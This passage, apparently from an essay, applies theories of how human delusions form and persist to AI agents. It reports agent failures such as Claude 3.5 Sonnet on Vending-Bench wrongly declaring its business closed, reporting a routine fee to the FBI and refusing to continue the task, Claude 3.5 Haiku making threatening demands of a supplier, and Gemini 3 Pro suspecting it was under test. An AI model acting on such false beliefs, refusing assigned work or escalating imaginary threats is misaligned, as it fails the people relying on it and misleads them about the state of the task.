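Explaining why people form beliefs too easily doesn't explain why they keep them. Drawing on research into animal memory, Corlett and three co-workers suggested in 2009 that the same faulty signal causes both.

When a tone has predicted food and the food stops coming, an animal learns that the tone no longer means food. In this process, called extinction, the new memory competes with the old one rather than erasing it. But recalling a memory can also make it temporarily changeable, after which the brain stores it again, sometimes more strongly. This is called reconsolidation. Which process prevails seems to depend on how clearly events contradict the memory. *Delusions and prediction error* (2015) describes an experiment on fear memories in crabs. Extinction followed when the researchers definitely disproved what the crabs expected, but the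 memory became stronger when they reminded the crabs of the frightening situation without disproving the expectation.

Suppose a person believes that an organisation sends messages through door colours, and another false error signal makes a parked van seem significant. The person recalls the belief to explain the van. Nothing about the van disproves the belief, so the brain stores it again, now stronger and with the van included. The next false signal restarts the cycle. This would explain why delusions can absorb contrary evidence. For example, Corlett and colleagues imagine a man with the Capgras delusion who concludes that "they're in on it" when he sees relatives hug his wife.

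The idea also implies that arguing with a deluded person could strengthen the delusion by reminding them of it. In 1978 Milton and colleagues reported that confrontation strengthened some patients' delusions. Therapists have had more success when they question the patient's evidence instead of the belief itself.

### The ketamine experiment

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that can briefly give healthy people distorted perceptions and delusion-like ideas. Corlett, Cambridge and colleagues (2013), in *Ketamine Effects on Memory Reconsolidation Favor a Learning Model of Delusions*, used it to test whether recalling a memory in that state strengthens it. They recruited 18 healthy volunteers for a procedure that took three days:

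1. On the first day, participants saw two pictures of spiders, 30 times each. A loud noise followed one of the pictures 70% of the time and never followed the other.
2. On the second day, during an infusion of ketamine or a placebo, they saw the picture that predicted the noise once, without the noise.
3. On the third day, with no infusion, they saw both pictures another 20 times without the noise, while electrodes measured how much they sweated.

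Each participant did this twice, at least a month apart, once with ketamine and once with the placebo. On the third day they sweated more at the picture they had seen under ketamine, and rated it more arousing but not more unpleasant. The effect was larger in people whose perceptions the drug had distorted more, with a correlation of 0.74. It was also larger in those who had shown unusual prediction-error responses in the allergy task at least four weeks earlier.

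The participants might simply have come to associate the picture with an unpleasant drug, so the researchers repeated the procedure with eight other people and pictures that predicted fruit juice. After a reminder under ketamine, these participants sucked harder on the tube when the picture appeared, which an unpleasant association would not explain. Their ratings of how much they expected to like the juice showed the same pattern, but only as a statistical trend in the full analysis.

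More importantly, the fear experiment included no picture that participants had learned to fear but did not see during the infusion, so it can't show that recall was necessary for the effect. The juice experiment did include such a comparison, and its sucking results support a role for recall, but it had only eight participants. Corlett and colleagues also report that replaying the noise revived the fear more strongly after ketamine. They give F(1, 15) = 2.1 and p < 0.05, but that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.17, so either the statistic is a misprint or the result isn't significant.

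A later experiment by members of the same group found that ketamine strengthened recalled fear memories in rodents too. Earlier animal studies had mostly found that such drugs weaken recalled memories, so the direction of the effect isn't settled. Sweating in response to a spider is also quite different from believing in a secret organisation. The experiment makes it more plausible that memories can grow stronger in this way, but it doesn't show that delusions do.

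### Why doesn't the next surprise destroy the belief?

A person who overreacts to surprises should also overreact to evidence against the delusion. The man with the neighbour gave the hostile look a precision of 9 and ended up with an estimate of 9 out of 10. If he gives friendly meetings the same precision, the first one brings his estimate down to 4.7 and ten of them bring it to 0.9. Someone who overrates every observation should therefore change their mind constantly, which isn't how deluded people behave.

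Corlett and colleagues concede that their 2007 model had this flaw. Besides reconsolidation, they suggest that people track how variable their prediction errors are. When errors keep coming and no change of belief reduces them, the brain starts to discount them, and the person learns not to update. If the man gives each friendly meeting after the hostile look a precision of only 0.1, ten meetings leave his estimate at 8.2. He formed the belief when he trusted surprises too much, and it survives because he now trusts them too little. Corlett and colleagues call this speculative, but Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues found low learning rates in paranoid people, which is consistent with it.

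The relief a belief brings may also help preserve it. *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* (Lancellotta and Bortolotti, 2019) discusses a proposal that constant error signals threaten to disable learning, and that a delusion prevents this by explaining the signals, so the person can keep dealing with their surroundings. An explanation that brings such relief would be hard to give up, even if it is frightening.

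*A cognitive account of belief* (2015) objects that even a single-cause account seems to need one mechanism for forming a delusion and another for maintaining it. The answers above fit this description. Misplaced prediction errors may trigger both mechanisms, but discounting new evidence is a different process from overreacting to it, and a person could presumably do one without the other.

### Are old beliefs too weak or too strong?

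Theorists also disagree about which precision is wrong. Some say deluded people trust their senses too much, so their old beliefs (priors) are too weak to resist odd signals. Others say deluded people trust their senses too little and interpret everything through priors that are too strong. Bortolotti and Miyazono observe that the first view explains well how delusions form, and the second how they last.

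*The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (2018) suggests that both could be true at different levels. On this view, the brain makes predictions in layers, from simple features such as shapes at the bottom to abstract ideas at the top. Priors might be weak at the bottom, which lets through odd perceptions, and strong at the top, where a belief about an organisation shapes how the person interprets them. The proposal is reasonable, but researchers have to say in advance which level a task measures. Otherwise they can explain weak priors in one experiment and strong priors in the next by assigning them to different levels afterwards.

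The scans raise a similar worry. In *Are delusions and/or referentiality associated with aberrant reward prediction error (RPE) signaling?*, García-León, Fuentes-Claramonte and colleagues (2025) scanned 78 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 43 healthy people as they learned by trial and error which of two images more often won them a 10-cent coin. The groups differed little overall, but patients with worse delusions had weaker prediction-error signals in many regions. The theory that random bursts of dopamine cause delusions would suggest stronger signals. Of two earlier meta-analyses, one found no reliable difference between patients and healthy people, and the other found increases in some regions and decreases in others.

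All the patients were taking antipsychotic drugs, which may have dampened the signals. Defenders can also reply that the account concerns errors about causes, as in the allergy task, not rewards. But *Abnormal reward prediction-error signalling in antipsychotic naive individuals with first-episode psychosis* (2018) cites earlier reports of blunted signals for both rewards and other outcomes. If stronger, weaker and misplaced signals all count as "aberrant", hardly any scan result could contradict the account.

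Predictions about behaviour are better tests of the account because they are easier to get wrong. Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues predicted that people with strong conviction in delusion-like beliefs would show weaker blocking, and they did. Normal blocking would have counted against the account.

### Rivals or allies?

In 2010 Corlett and co-authors argued that "a single deficit in Bayesian inference" explains delusions better than two separate factors. By 2016 Corlett and colleagues thought the two accounts conflicted less than they seemed to. In their view, the two-factor account describes perception and belief as separate parts of the mind, while theirs describes a process that both share. A disturbance at the bottom of the brain's hierarchy would produce a strange experience, and one at the top would impair the evaluation of beliefs. They still maintain that enough disruption at either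 level can cause a delusion on its own.

Miyazono, Bortolotti and Broome think the two accounts can be combined in two ways. Prediction errors could provide the first factor, since the missing response to a familiar face is a mismatch between what the brain expects and what it gets. Or a fault in handling prediction errors could be the second factor, because assigning too much precision to new observations would produce much the same bias that McKay describes.

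The frontal patients, who apparently lack the bodily response but still recognise their spouses, are the best test of whether one fault is enough to cause the delusion. A prediction-error theorist could say that these patients assign little precision to the missing response, so it barely changes what they believe. But then the Capgras patient has two abnormalities: the response is missing, and its absence is given too much weight. This is a two-factor explanation in different terms, and seems to be the most convincing one available. The two-factor account has always needed a specific proposal about what the second factor might be, and the prediction-error account adds one.

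Researchers still disagree about whether misjudged reliability alone could cause a lasting delusion, without a separate impairment in evaluating beliefs. This is hard to test in patients because nobody can set the precision that a brain assigns to a signal.

### What the account predicts for an agent

An experimenter can at least change what an AI agent reads about how reliable a source is. The comparison with a brain is loose, because an agent has to store what it learns from a surprise as text. But the account yields three predictions that researchers could check in an agent's logs and memory file.

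If this account applies to agents, an agent should record surprising events more often and more firmly than the evidence warrants. If the sales agent makes 40 calls to its export tool and one fails, it is reasonable to note the failure, but not to write that the tool is broken and leave out the 39 successes. Blocking provides a stricter test. Suppose the agent has already read a notice that the whole network is down, and then an export fails. The notice explains the failure, so the agent has learned almost nothing about the tool. If it still writes "the export tool is broken", it has made the same mistake as the allergist who suspects mushrooms.

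The account also predicts that misjudged reliability is enough to entrench a false belief in an agent that otherwise evaluates its beliefs well. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a sound agent the same false status page, which lists the tool as out of service. They would tell one copy that the page is often out of date, and the other that it comes directly from the tool and that success messages are unreliable. The second copy should keep the belief through several successful exports. If it gives the belief up as soon as a PDF appears, the two-factor account explains the result better, since it predicts that a sound agent will recover. The warning about success messages is necessary because trust in the page alone would give way to enough contrary evidence, as the man's view of his neighbour does.

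Finally, recalling and rewriting a belief should strengthen it even when the agent learns nothing new. To test this, two copies of an agent could start with the note "export failed once, cause unknown". One would reread and rewrite the note in each of ten sessions without using the export tool, while the other would work on unrelated tasks without seeing the note. Both would then see the same successful export. The copy that kept rewriting the note should be slower to correct it, and its later versions may sound more certain than the first. If both copies correct the note equally readily, this part of the account doesn't carry over to agents.

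## What could play the part of an anomalous experience in an agent

In people, the first factor is abnormal data, such as the missing bodily response in the Capgras delusion. An agent has no nervous system, so something else has to suggest the false belief. Here, an input counts as anomalous if it makes a false claim seem more probable to the agent, given what the agent already assumes.

The last clause matters because the data are often accurate. An agent's own failed action can look like a fault in the world, as when the sales agent misspells a file name and gets a genuine error message, or when Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed its misclicks on its computer. A model can misread a screen or the output of a tool. Its training knowledge can be out of date, so that a correct date looks wrong. Someone else can also plant a false record where the agent will read it. All of these meet the definition, but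 only the planted record is false before the agent reads it. In the other cases, the error comes from the agent, much as a Capgras patient's wife looks the same as ever and the fault is in his response to her.

### From a late delivery to a report to the FBI

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. The agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It ordered goods by email from simulated suppliers and gave instructions to a second model, which could stock the machine, set prices and collect cash. It saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of one), but it could save notes. Each model had five runs of at most 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. However, every model had runs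 that went badly wrong.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days:

1. The model believed that its order had arrived when it hadn't. In most of the failed runs, a supplier's email gave an expected date, and the model assumed on the morning of that date that the goods were there, although they could come later in the day.
2. It told the second model to stock the machine. The second model reported errors, because the goods were not in storage.
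3. It got a rule wrong. The simulation would end if the agent failed to pay its fee for 10 days in a row, but the model thought that 10 days without sales would end it.
4. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, and wrote to imaginary executives about a "critical system failure".
5. It announced that the business had closed.
6. The $2 fee continued. The model called it an unauthorised charge, and then reported it to the FBI as a cybercrime.
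7. When the program prompted it to carry on, it refused, on the grounds that "the business is dead".

By the model's own count, the supposed thieves had taken $24 and $476 was left, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

The errors in step 2 were very weak evidence of a broken system. Suppose that goods arrive by the morning of the due date 30% of the time, and the stocking system is faulty 1% of the time. Stocking fails if the goods are missing or the system is faulty, so it fails on 70.3% of such mornings. After a failure, the probability of a fault is 0.01 / 0.703, about 1.4%. But if a model is certain the goods are there, a fault is the only explanation left for the same error.

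The $2 daily fee misled the model in a similar way. It was among the most predictable events in the simulation, and it became surprising only because the model thought it had shut the business down. The false belief had turned a routine charge into an anomalous input that recurred every day.

Contrary evidence was easy to get. Backlund and Petersson note that a person could have recovered by waiting for the delivery confirmation or checking the storage again later. The model kept asserting its account for most of the 685 messages after its refusal, until its replies were blank. However, Vending-Bench has no separate sessions, and it isn't clear that the model saved the belief in its notes, so the case meets most of the definition of an entrenched false belief but perhaps not all of it.

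In other runs, similar misunderstandings led to quite different beliefs. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and decided that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It eventually gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. Gemini 1.5 Pro thought it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money, and in another of its runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that an email about the delivery was dated after its attempt to stock the machine, and it began selling again.

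In delusions that follow a brain injury, the abnormal data largely determine what the delusion is about. Here the failed stocking explains why the agents thought something was wrong, but not what they blamed.

A shortage of memory probably doesn't explain the failures either. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context window filled. Backlund and Petersson also tested a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, with windows of different sizes, and it did worse with the larger ones.

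The best newer models no longer break down like this. Backlund and Petersson's company has replaced the benchmark with a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance. The new version also provides better tools for notes and reminders, which may account for some of the improvement. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led GPT-6 Astra by $16,484 to $15,515, according to a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

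Newer models don't always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, while the older Opus 5 averaged $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. But low earnings can come from weak negotiation, so we can't tell from the scores alone how often an agent still acts on a false belief.

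### Misread screens in Pokémon Red

An agent can correct a mistake about a delivery by looking again, but a model with poor perception may get the same misleading data every time it looks.

*Research Notes*, an anonymous account from 2025, describes how Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 played the video game Pokémon Red. The program gave each model a screenshot, a text description of the game state, and coloured squares marking where the player could and couldn't walk. The models still mistook open ground for buildings and confused characters with objects. In the opening bedroom, they usually went straight to the bed or a plant, confident that it was the staircase. They then typically spent 50 to 70 actions wandering before they found the real stairs more or less by accident.

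The models differed in how well they recovered from mistakes. o3 was wrong by two squares about the position of the balls that contain the player's first Pokémon, and it searched the wrong place for hundreds of actions although the screen showed that they weren't there. Another time, it spent 800 actions, at a cost of about $100, mistaking something else for a Pokémon Center, where players heal their Pokémon. Claude 3.7 made similar mistakes but was noticeably better at dismissing its own earlier claims as nonsense.

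All three models misread the screen, so misreading alone can't explain why o3 was slower to recover. The contrast is a little like the one between the Capgras patients and the frontal patients who lack the same response but have no delusion. But the evidence here is much weaker, because it comes from one person's impressions of a few runs. o3 was also better at remembering what was in its context window, including its own mistakes.

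The researcher also tried to correct the input by adding a line of text that gave the models their location, taken directly from the game's memory. The models still argued fairly often that the line must be wrong, and only a stern instruction to trust it absolutely suppressed this. The prediction-error account would lead us to expect that the models would need to know how reliable the data were, since precision sets how much an observation changes a belief. But a model can obey an order to trust a source without judging the source to be reliable, so this isn't a clean test of the account.

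### A date that looked simulated

A model's training text ends before anyone can use the model, so an agent should expect the date in its prompt to be later than most of what it has read about. Gemini 3 Pro seems not to have expected this. Kozobarich and Horwitz report in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that the agent believed it was operating in a "simulated 2025" and suspected it might be in a test. They think Gemini 3 models' general reluctance to accept that time had passed since their training probably made this worse.

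A correct date can support a false belief. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent starts with a 10% probability that its surroundings are simulated, and that 30% of simulations would show a date as late as the one in its prompt. If the agent treats the end of its training as the present, it may think a real prompt would show such a date only 1% of the time. The date would then be 30 times as likely in a simulation as in a real prompt, which raises the probability of a simulation to 77%. But if the agent remembers that people use models long after training, it should expect a late date in almost every real prompt. The date would then be only about 0.3 times as likely in a simulation, and the probability falls to about 3%.

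Kozobarich and Horwitz are outside observers who call their account far from rigorous. They also suspect that a smaller model writes the version of Gemini's thoughts that viewers can read. If so, some of the confusion may come from that model. They give no example of an action that depended on the date, so Gemini 3 Pro may have stated this belief without acting on it.

Sometimes an agent is right to suspect a simulation. Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 with $9,628, recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. 新智元 reports that it thought a supplier's collapse was a set-up and customers' complaints were test questions. It was right about being in a simulation, and the designers had built in such events, so this isn't an entrenched false belief. The belief may still have cost the agent money. It placed only small orders and paid 40% more than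 necessary for the same goods, although Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to its caution.

### Are these inputs abnormal?

For a patient, abnormal data means a signal that most people don't get. Hardly any of these inputs are abnormal in that sense. Late deliveries and misleading error messages are part of ordinary work, and the person who tried Vending-Bench didn't go bankrupt in the same simulation. Outdated knowledge is normal for a language model. Misreading the screen would be abnormal in a person, but it was typical of all three models in the Pokémon experiment.

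A more useful question may be whether the input recurs. Coltheart and colleagues argue that a Capgras patient relapses because he gets the same odd signal whenever he sees his wife. Misread screens and outdated training are most like this. The model can misread the same bedroom every time it looks, and any prompt that includes the date can revive its suspicion that it is in a simulation. A single failed action doesn't recur unless the agent repeats it, but the belief it leads to can make ordinary events look strange, as with the $2 fee.

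If the inputs are ordinary errors, they may explain why a false belief started but not why it lasted, because agents meet such errors constantly and often recover. This is a problem for Maher's one-factor account, which requires an experience that would mislead a good reasoner. With the numbers above, a good reasoner who failed to stock the machine would put the probability of a fault at 1.4%. The two-factor account fits this better, but its first factor becomes little more than an opportunity for error. Its prediction that removing the input would prevent the belief is also less useful in practice, because nobody can rule out every late delivery.

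### Does surprise decide what an agent records?

In the prediction-error account, a faulty signal marks unimportant events as surprising, and the person learns from them. Most current agents don't seem to have such a signal controlling what goes into their notes. The AI Village's server encourages agents to write notes after about 40 actions, whatever has happened. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day, including whether the day had been good or bad, but never looked at these summaries again. The models that played Pokémon Red often failed to write down how they had solved a puzzle that took a very long time, because they had no sense of the time spent. An agent can decide that something was surprising and write it down, but no measured error determines how strongly it records the event.

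Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, is the nearest engineered equivalent of such a signal. It includes a small network that serves as memory, and the weights of this network change while the model reads. For each new piece of text, the memory predicts some content from a cue, and the size of its error determines how much it changes:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

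$$M_t = (1 - \phi_t) M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $M$ is the memory's weights, $x_t$ is the new text, and $\ell$ is the squared error of the prediction. The term $-\nabla \ell$ is the change to the weights that would reduce the error fastest, and it is larger when the error is larger. $S_t$ is the surprise that the model writes into memory. The number $\theta$ sets how much the new error counts, $\eta$ sets how much earlier surprise carries over, and $\phi$ sets how much of the old memory fades. During training, the model learns to set these three numbers according to what it is reading.

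If the memory were a single number, with no carry-over and no fading, this would be the allergist's learning rule. With carry-over, a surprise keeps changing the memory after it has passed. Suppose a failed export changes the memory by 0.5, half of each surprise carries over, and the model then reads unrelated text that it predicts perfectly. The memory still changes by another 0.25, then 0.125, and so on, so the total change approaches 1, twice the initial change.

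Such a memory wouldn't necessarily entrench false beliefs. A later successful export would also be surprising, and would shift the memory back. Even without new evidence, the memory of the failure would fade, whereas a sentence in a memory file stays the same until someone edits it. But nobody could find and delete a false belief in Titans just by reading its memory.

The researchers tested Titans on tasks such as predicting text and finding facts in very long documents. Nobody seems to have tested whether it acquires false beliefs or keeps them despite contrary evidence. One test would be to have it read a log with 39 successful exports and one failure, ask it whether the export tool works, and then repeat the test with the carry-over switched off.

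## Treating one's own past output as evidence

Much of what an agent reads, including its notes, is text it wrote itself. This text is a fairly reliable record of what the agent did, but it is weak evidence that the agent was right. An agent that overlooks this can count its own earlier claims as evidence for a false belief, even if nothing goes wrong in its environment and it reads every screen correctly.

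### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021), a DeepMind report, explains the error with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of these games, which include the expert's choice and the contents of the opened box, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

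When the model only observes the expert, it correctly infers that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens. When the model has to play, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the real probability is still one half. It would have made the same error about box 2 if it had picked that.

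The mistake is to condition on an action instead of treating it as an intervention, which statisticians write as $do(a)$. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result, the two calculations are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

Learning from an expert's action differs from learning from the model's own action only in the term $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would have chosen this action if $\theta$ were true. The expert's choice is evidence because it depends on what the expert knows. Since the model's own choice doesn't depend on the expert's knowledge, the model should drop the term and learn only from the results of its action.

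The result soon corrects the mistake in the box game, but it may not in a longer game. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitated this expert and treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of the three 20-round runs printed in their report. In one of those two runs, it played machine 3 nineteen times and won only five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it found the best machine in all three runs.

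The model weighed each loss correctly, but the losses failed to correct it because it gave more weight to its own decision to play. The expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 when machine 3 is best as when machine 1 is best. A loss on machine 3 is only a third as likely when machine 3 is best as when machine 1 is best. A model that counts both the choice and the loss as evidence multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3, so each time it plays machine 3 and loses, its odds that machine 3 is better than machine 1 double. They should fall to a third of their previous value, because only the loss is evidence.

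Something similar could happen with language. People who write "the export tool is broken" usually have a reason, so a model trained on their text learns to treat such sentences as evidence. If the model writes the sentence as a guess and then finds it in its context window, it may treat the guess as evidence too. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the other evidence is clear, and large when that evidence is ambiguous and the agent can't gather more. They also show that training can prevent it if the model chooses its own actions and the trainer scores them against what an informed expert would have done, so their argument doesn't establish that current agents make this mistake.

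### Wrong sums lead to more wrong sums

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this first test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

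A model that gets 99% of turns right has an even chance of completing about 69 turns without a mistake, so some runs would contain errors even if accuracy stayed constant. But accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The cause could have been the length of the context or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

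| Models | Accuracy at turn 100, no errors in the history | Effect of adding errors to the history |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models without thinking | Lower than on the first turn | Accuracy falls further |
| Models with over 200 billion weights, without thinking | Near perfect | Accuracy still falls |
| Qwen3 models with thinking | Stable | None, even when every earlier answer is wrong |

Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier errors. Larger models coped better with a long context but were no less susceptible to errors in it. This is probably because training teaches models to predict how a text will continue, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Larger models are better at this kind of prediction, so their size would not make them less susceptible.

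The thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, may have avoided this problem for either of two reasons. One is that their training rewarded correct answers rather than probable continuations. The other is that they approached each turn afresh, because the software deleted their earlier reasoning and their new reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers. If the second reason matters more, agents may have less protection than these results suggest, because the AI Village includes an agent's recent thoughts in its prompt, and a memory file is useful only if the agent refers back to it.

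Asking for step-by-step reasoning was not enough to protect the Gemma 3 models. Sinha and colleagues also told models to recheck the previous total in every turn. This helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled its context window and its accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. A sliding window, which shows the model only its most recent turns, worked better, and Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows. But a running sum requires only the last total, whereas an agent often needs to know about much earlier events.

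The study measures error rates, not beliefs about the world. It counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A model could therefore carry a false total through 99 turns and still be scored as correct on every one. The results show that mistakes make new mistakes more likely, but they don't show that a model holds on to any particular mistake.

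Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. In some of these failures, the agent noticed that something had gone wrong but blamed the wrong cause because of what it had written earlier, which is closer to a false belief. The researchers admit that deciding which steps were mistakes is a matter of judgement.

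Later studies found related effects in harder problems. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, report that failed attempts in the context lowered the performance of 11 models by 10–20%, and that the new errors had a similar structure to the old ones. The effect remained even when a model had correctly checked the earlier attempt. On a set of spatial reasoning problems, *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often models solved each problem with and without two of their own earlier mistakes in the context. The two rates were barely correlated for GPT-4.1 (0.13), so the mistakes could also make it fail problems it usually solved. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

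### Can a model hold on to one false claim?

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, process a ledger one record at a time and begin each answer with the number of records so far. In 20 runs of 400 steps, the model never miscounted. Serval then changed one of the model's answers, at about step 100, so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number and had not corrected itself 20 steps later. In a second set of runs, Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, and the model returned to the true count within two steps each time.

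The model could have discovered the mistake by counting the messages. But its instructions were to carry the count forward, so it may simply have been following them. The experiment shows that a false claim can last when nothing draws the model's attention to the evidence against it.

Serval also tested correction under constant disruption, with irrelevant text before every message. The count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without reminders, but in none when a reminder accompanied each message. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable. The count stayed right to the end in four of the 15 runs that received one, recovered but later failed again in four, and never recovered in five. In another run it was right only briefly, and the last run ended too soon to tell.

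In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) wrote "yes" or "no" into a model's own turn as its answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked another, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. Other questions were about foods, animals and social groups. Across 22 models, none of which reasoned before answering, the planted answer affected the next one. Suppressing one pattern of activity inside each model removed at least 83% of the effect.

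Armstrong had chosen the first answer, so it contained no information about chess. But the main version of the experiment told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in a survey, and a person's first answer reveals something about what they will say next. A good reasoner would take that answer into account, so the result isn't clear evidence of the mistake in the prize-or-frog game.

### Counting one failure four times

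Suppose the sales agent's export fails once, which makes it 21% probable that the tool is broken, or odds of 5 to 19. It writes "export failed" in its memory file. At the start of each of the next three sessions it reads the note and counts it as a new failure. Each reading multiplies the odds by 5:

$$\frac{5}{19} \times 5 \times 5 \times 5 = \frac{625}{19} \approx 32.9$$

The agent now considers it 97% probable that the tool is broken, although it hasn't tried the tool again. Then an export succeeds. The agent correctly divides the odds by 8.2, which leaves them at about 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the tool is broken. An agent that had counted the failure only once would make the same update and end up at 3%.

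If the agent keeps rereading the note, its own output can outweigh the evidence from later successes, as with the slot machine. Suppose the agent is 97% sure that the tool is broken, and in each later session it reads the note once and completes one export. It would need eight successful exports before it thought that the tool probably worked. If it reads the note twice for every export, its odds that the tool is broken triple each time (5 × 5 / 8.2), even though the tool works and every export succeeds.

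Double counting favours whatever is in the notes, whether true or false. If the agent also wrote "export succeeded" and reread that just as often, it would become too sure that the tool works. But an agent is perhaps more likely to write down a failure than a routine success.

Some current models count copies of a report as separate evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*) gave models three reports from each of two sources on a yes-or-no question. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt explained how far reports from the same source depended on one another. Three exact copies should count as one report. Claude Haiku 5.5, with thinking off, counted them as about 2.9, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 86% instead of 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning on, weighed dependent reports almost perfectly, while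 GPT-6 Luna, without reasoning, gave the evidence too little weight. Telling Haiku to count each source once improved its answers when the reports were copies but made them worse when the reports were independent.

These models knew which reports came from the same source, and none of the reports were their own, but an agent may not know where its notes came from. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on what reports say can give the right answer for both copies and independent reports. When a memory file says twice that an export failed, the right probability is 57% if there were two failures and 21% if the agent copied one note. The text is the same in both cases, so the agent needs to know where each note came from, and summaries can lose that information.

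### Circular inference in schizophrenia

*Circular inferences in schizophrenia* (Jardri and Denève, 2013) suggests that a similar fault in the brain can lead to delusions, when signals reverberate between areas that process the senses and areas that hold expectations. Normally, inhibition cancels a returning signal that only repeats what an area has already sent. When inhibition is too weak, the brain mistakes the repeated signal for new information and counts it again.

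Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*. They showed 25 patients and 25 healthy people a fisher holding a red fish, and asked them to rate how likely it was that the fish came from the left or the right lake. Participants first saw two baskets, whose sizes indicated which lake the fisher preferred, and then the proportion of red fish in each lake. If the baskets are the same size, and 60% of the fish in the right lake are red compared with 40% in the left, the probability that the fish came from the right lake is 60%. Someone who counts the red fish as evidence three times would put it at 77%.

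The patients' confidence rose more steeply with the evidence than Bayes' rule allows. Trusting the picture too much can't explain this, because even someone who trusted it completely would count the evidence only once. A model with double counting fitted the answers better than one in which people trusted the two sources to different degrees. Patients who overcounted what they saw also had more severe delusions, with a correlation of 0.61. Those who overcounted the baskets tended instead to have symptoms such as emotional withdrawal.

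The healthy participants also double-counted a little. A later study with the same task, *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits*, found that models with double counting best fit its whole sample, so a moderate amount seems to be normal. The evidence on schizophrenia is less consistent than this experiment suggests, since *Taking others into account* (2021) describes mixed findings about where patients' inference goes wrong.

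The sales agent's repeated failure is most like overcounting what one sees, because it starts with a real observation. If the agent had only guessed that the tool was broken and later mistaken its guess for a report, the error would be more like overcounting an expectation. The greatest difference is that the brain's overcounting would last only for a single judgement about a fish, whereas an agent can count its note again in every session until someone deletes it.

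### Bad data or bad judgement?

In the two-factor account, self-conditioning could belong to the first factor, because the agent's earlier output is misleading text that it reads. If so, removing that text should help, and it did, both with error-free histories and with the sliding window.

However, a history in which every answer was wrong did not affect the Qwen3 thinking models. Two-factor theorists infer a second factor from this kind of contrast. The inference is weaker here because the thinking models never mentioned their earlier answers. They may have ignored the bad data rather than evaluated it well, and an agent that depends on its notes can't ignore them.

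The results of Cheng and colleagues don't fit either factor neatly, because a model can judge an earlier attempt correctly and still tend towards the errors in it. Part of self-conditioning is therefore probably imitation, which needn't involve a false belief.

Double counting is more relevant to entrenched beliefs, and it makes the two factors harder to separate. Within a single reading they are distinct, because the note is the data and counting it as a new failure is a mistake in evaluating it. But the mistake makes the agent more confident, and it may then state the belief more confidently in a new note, which becomes the data for the next reading. The second factor has then produced the first, whereas under the two-factor account each should be able to occur without the other.

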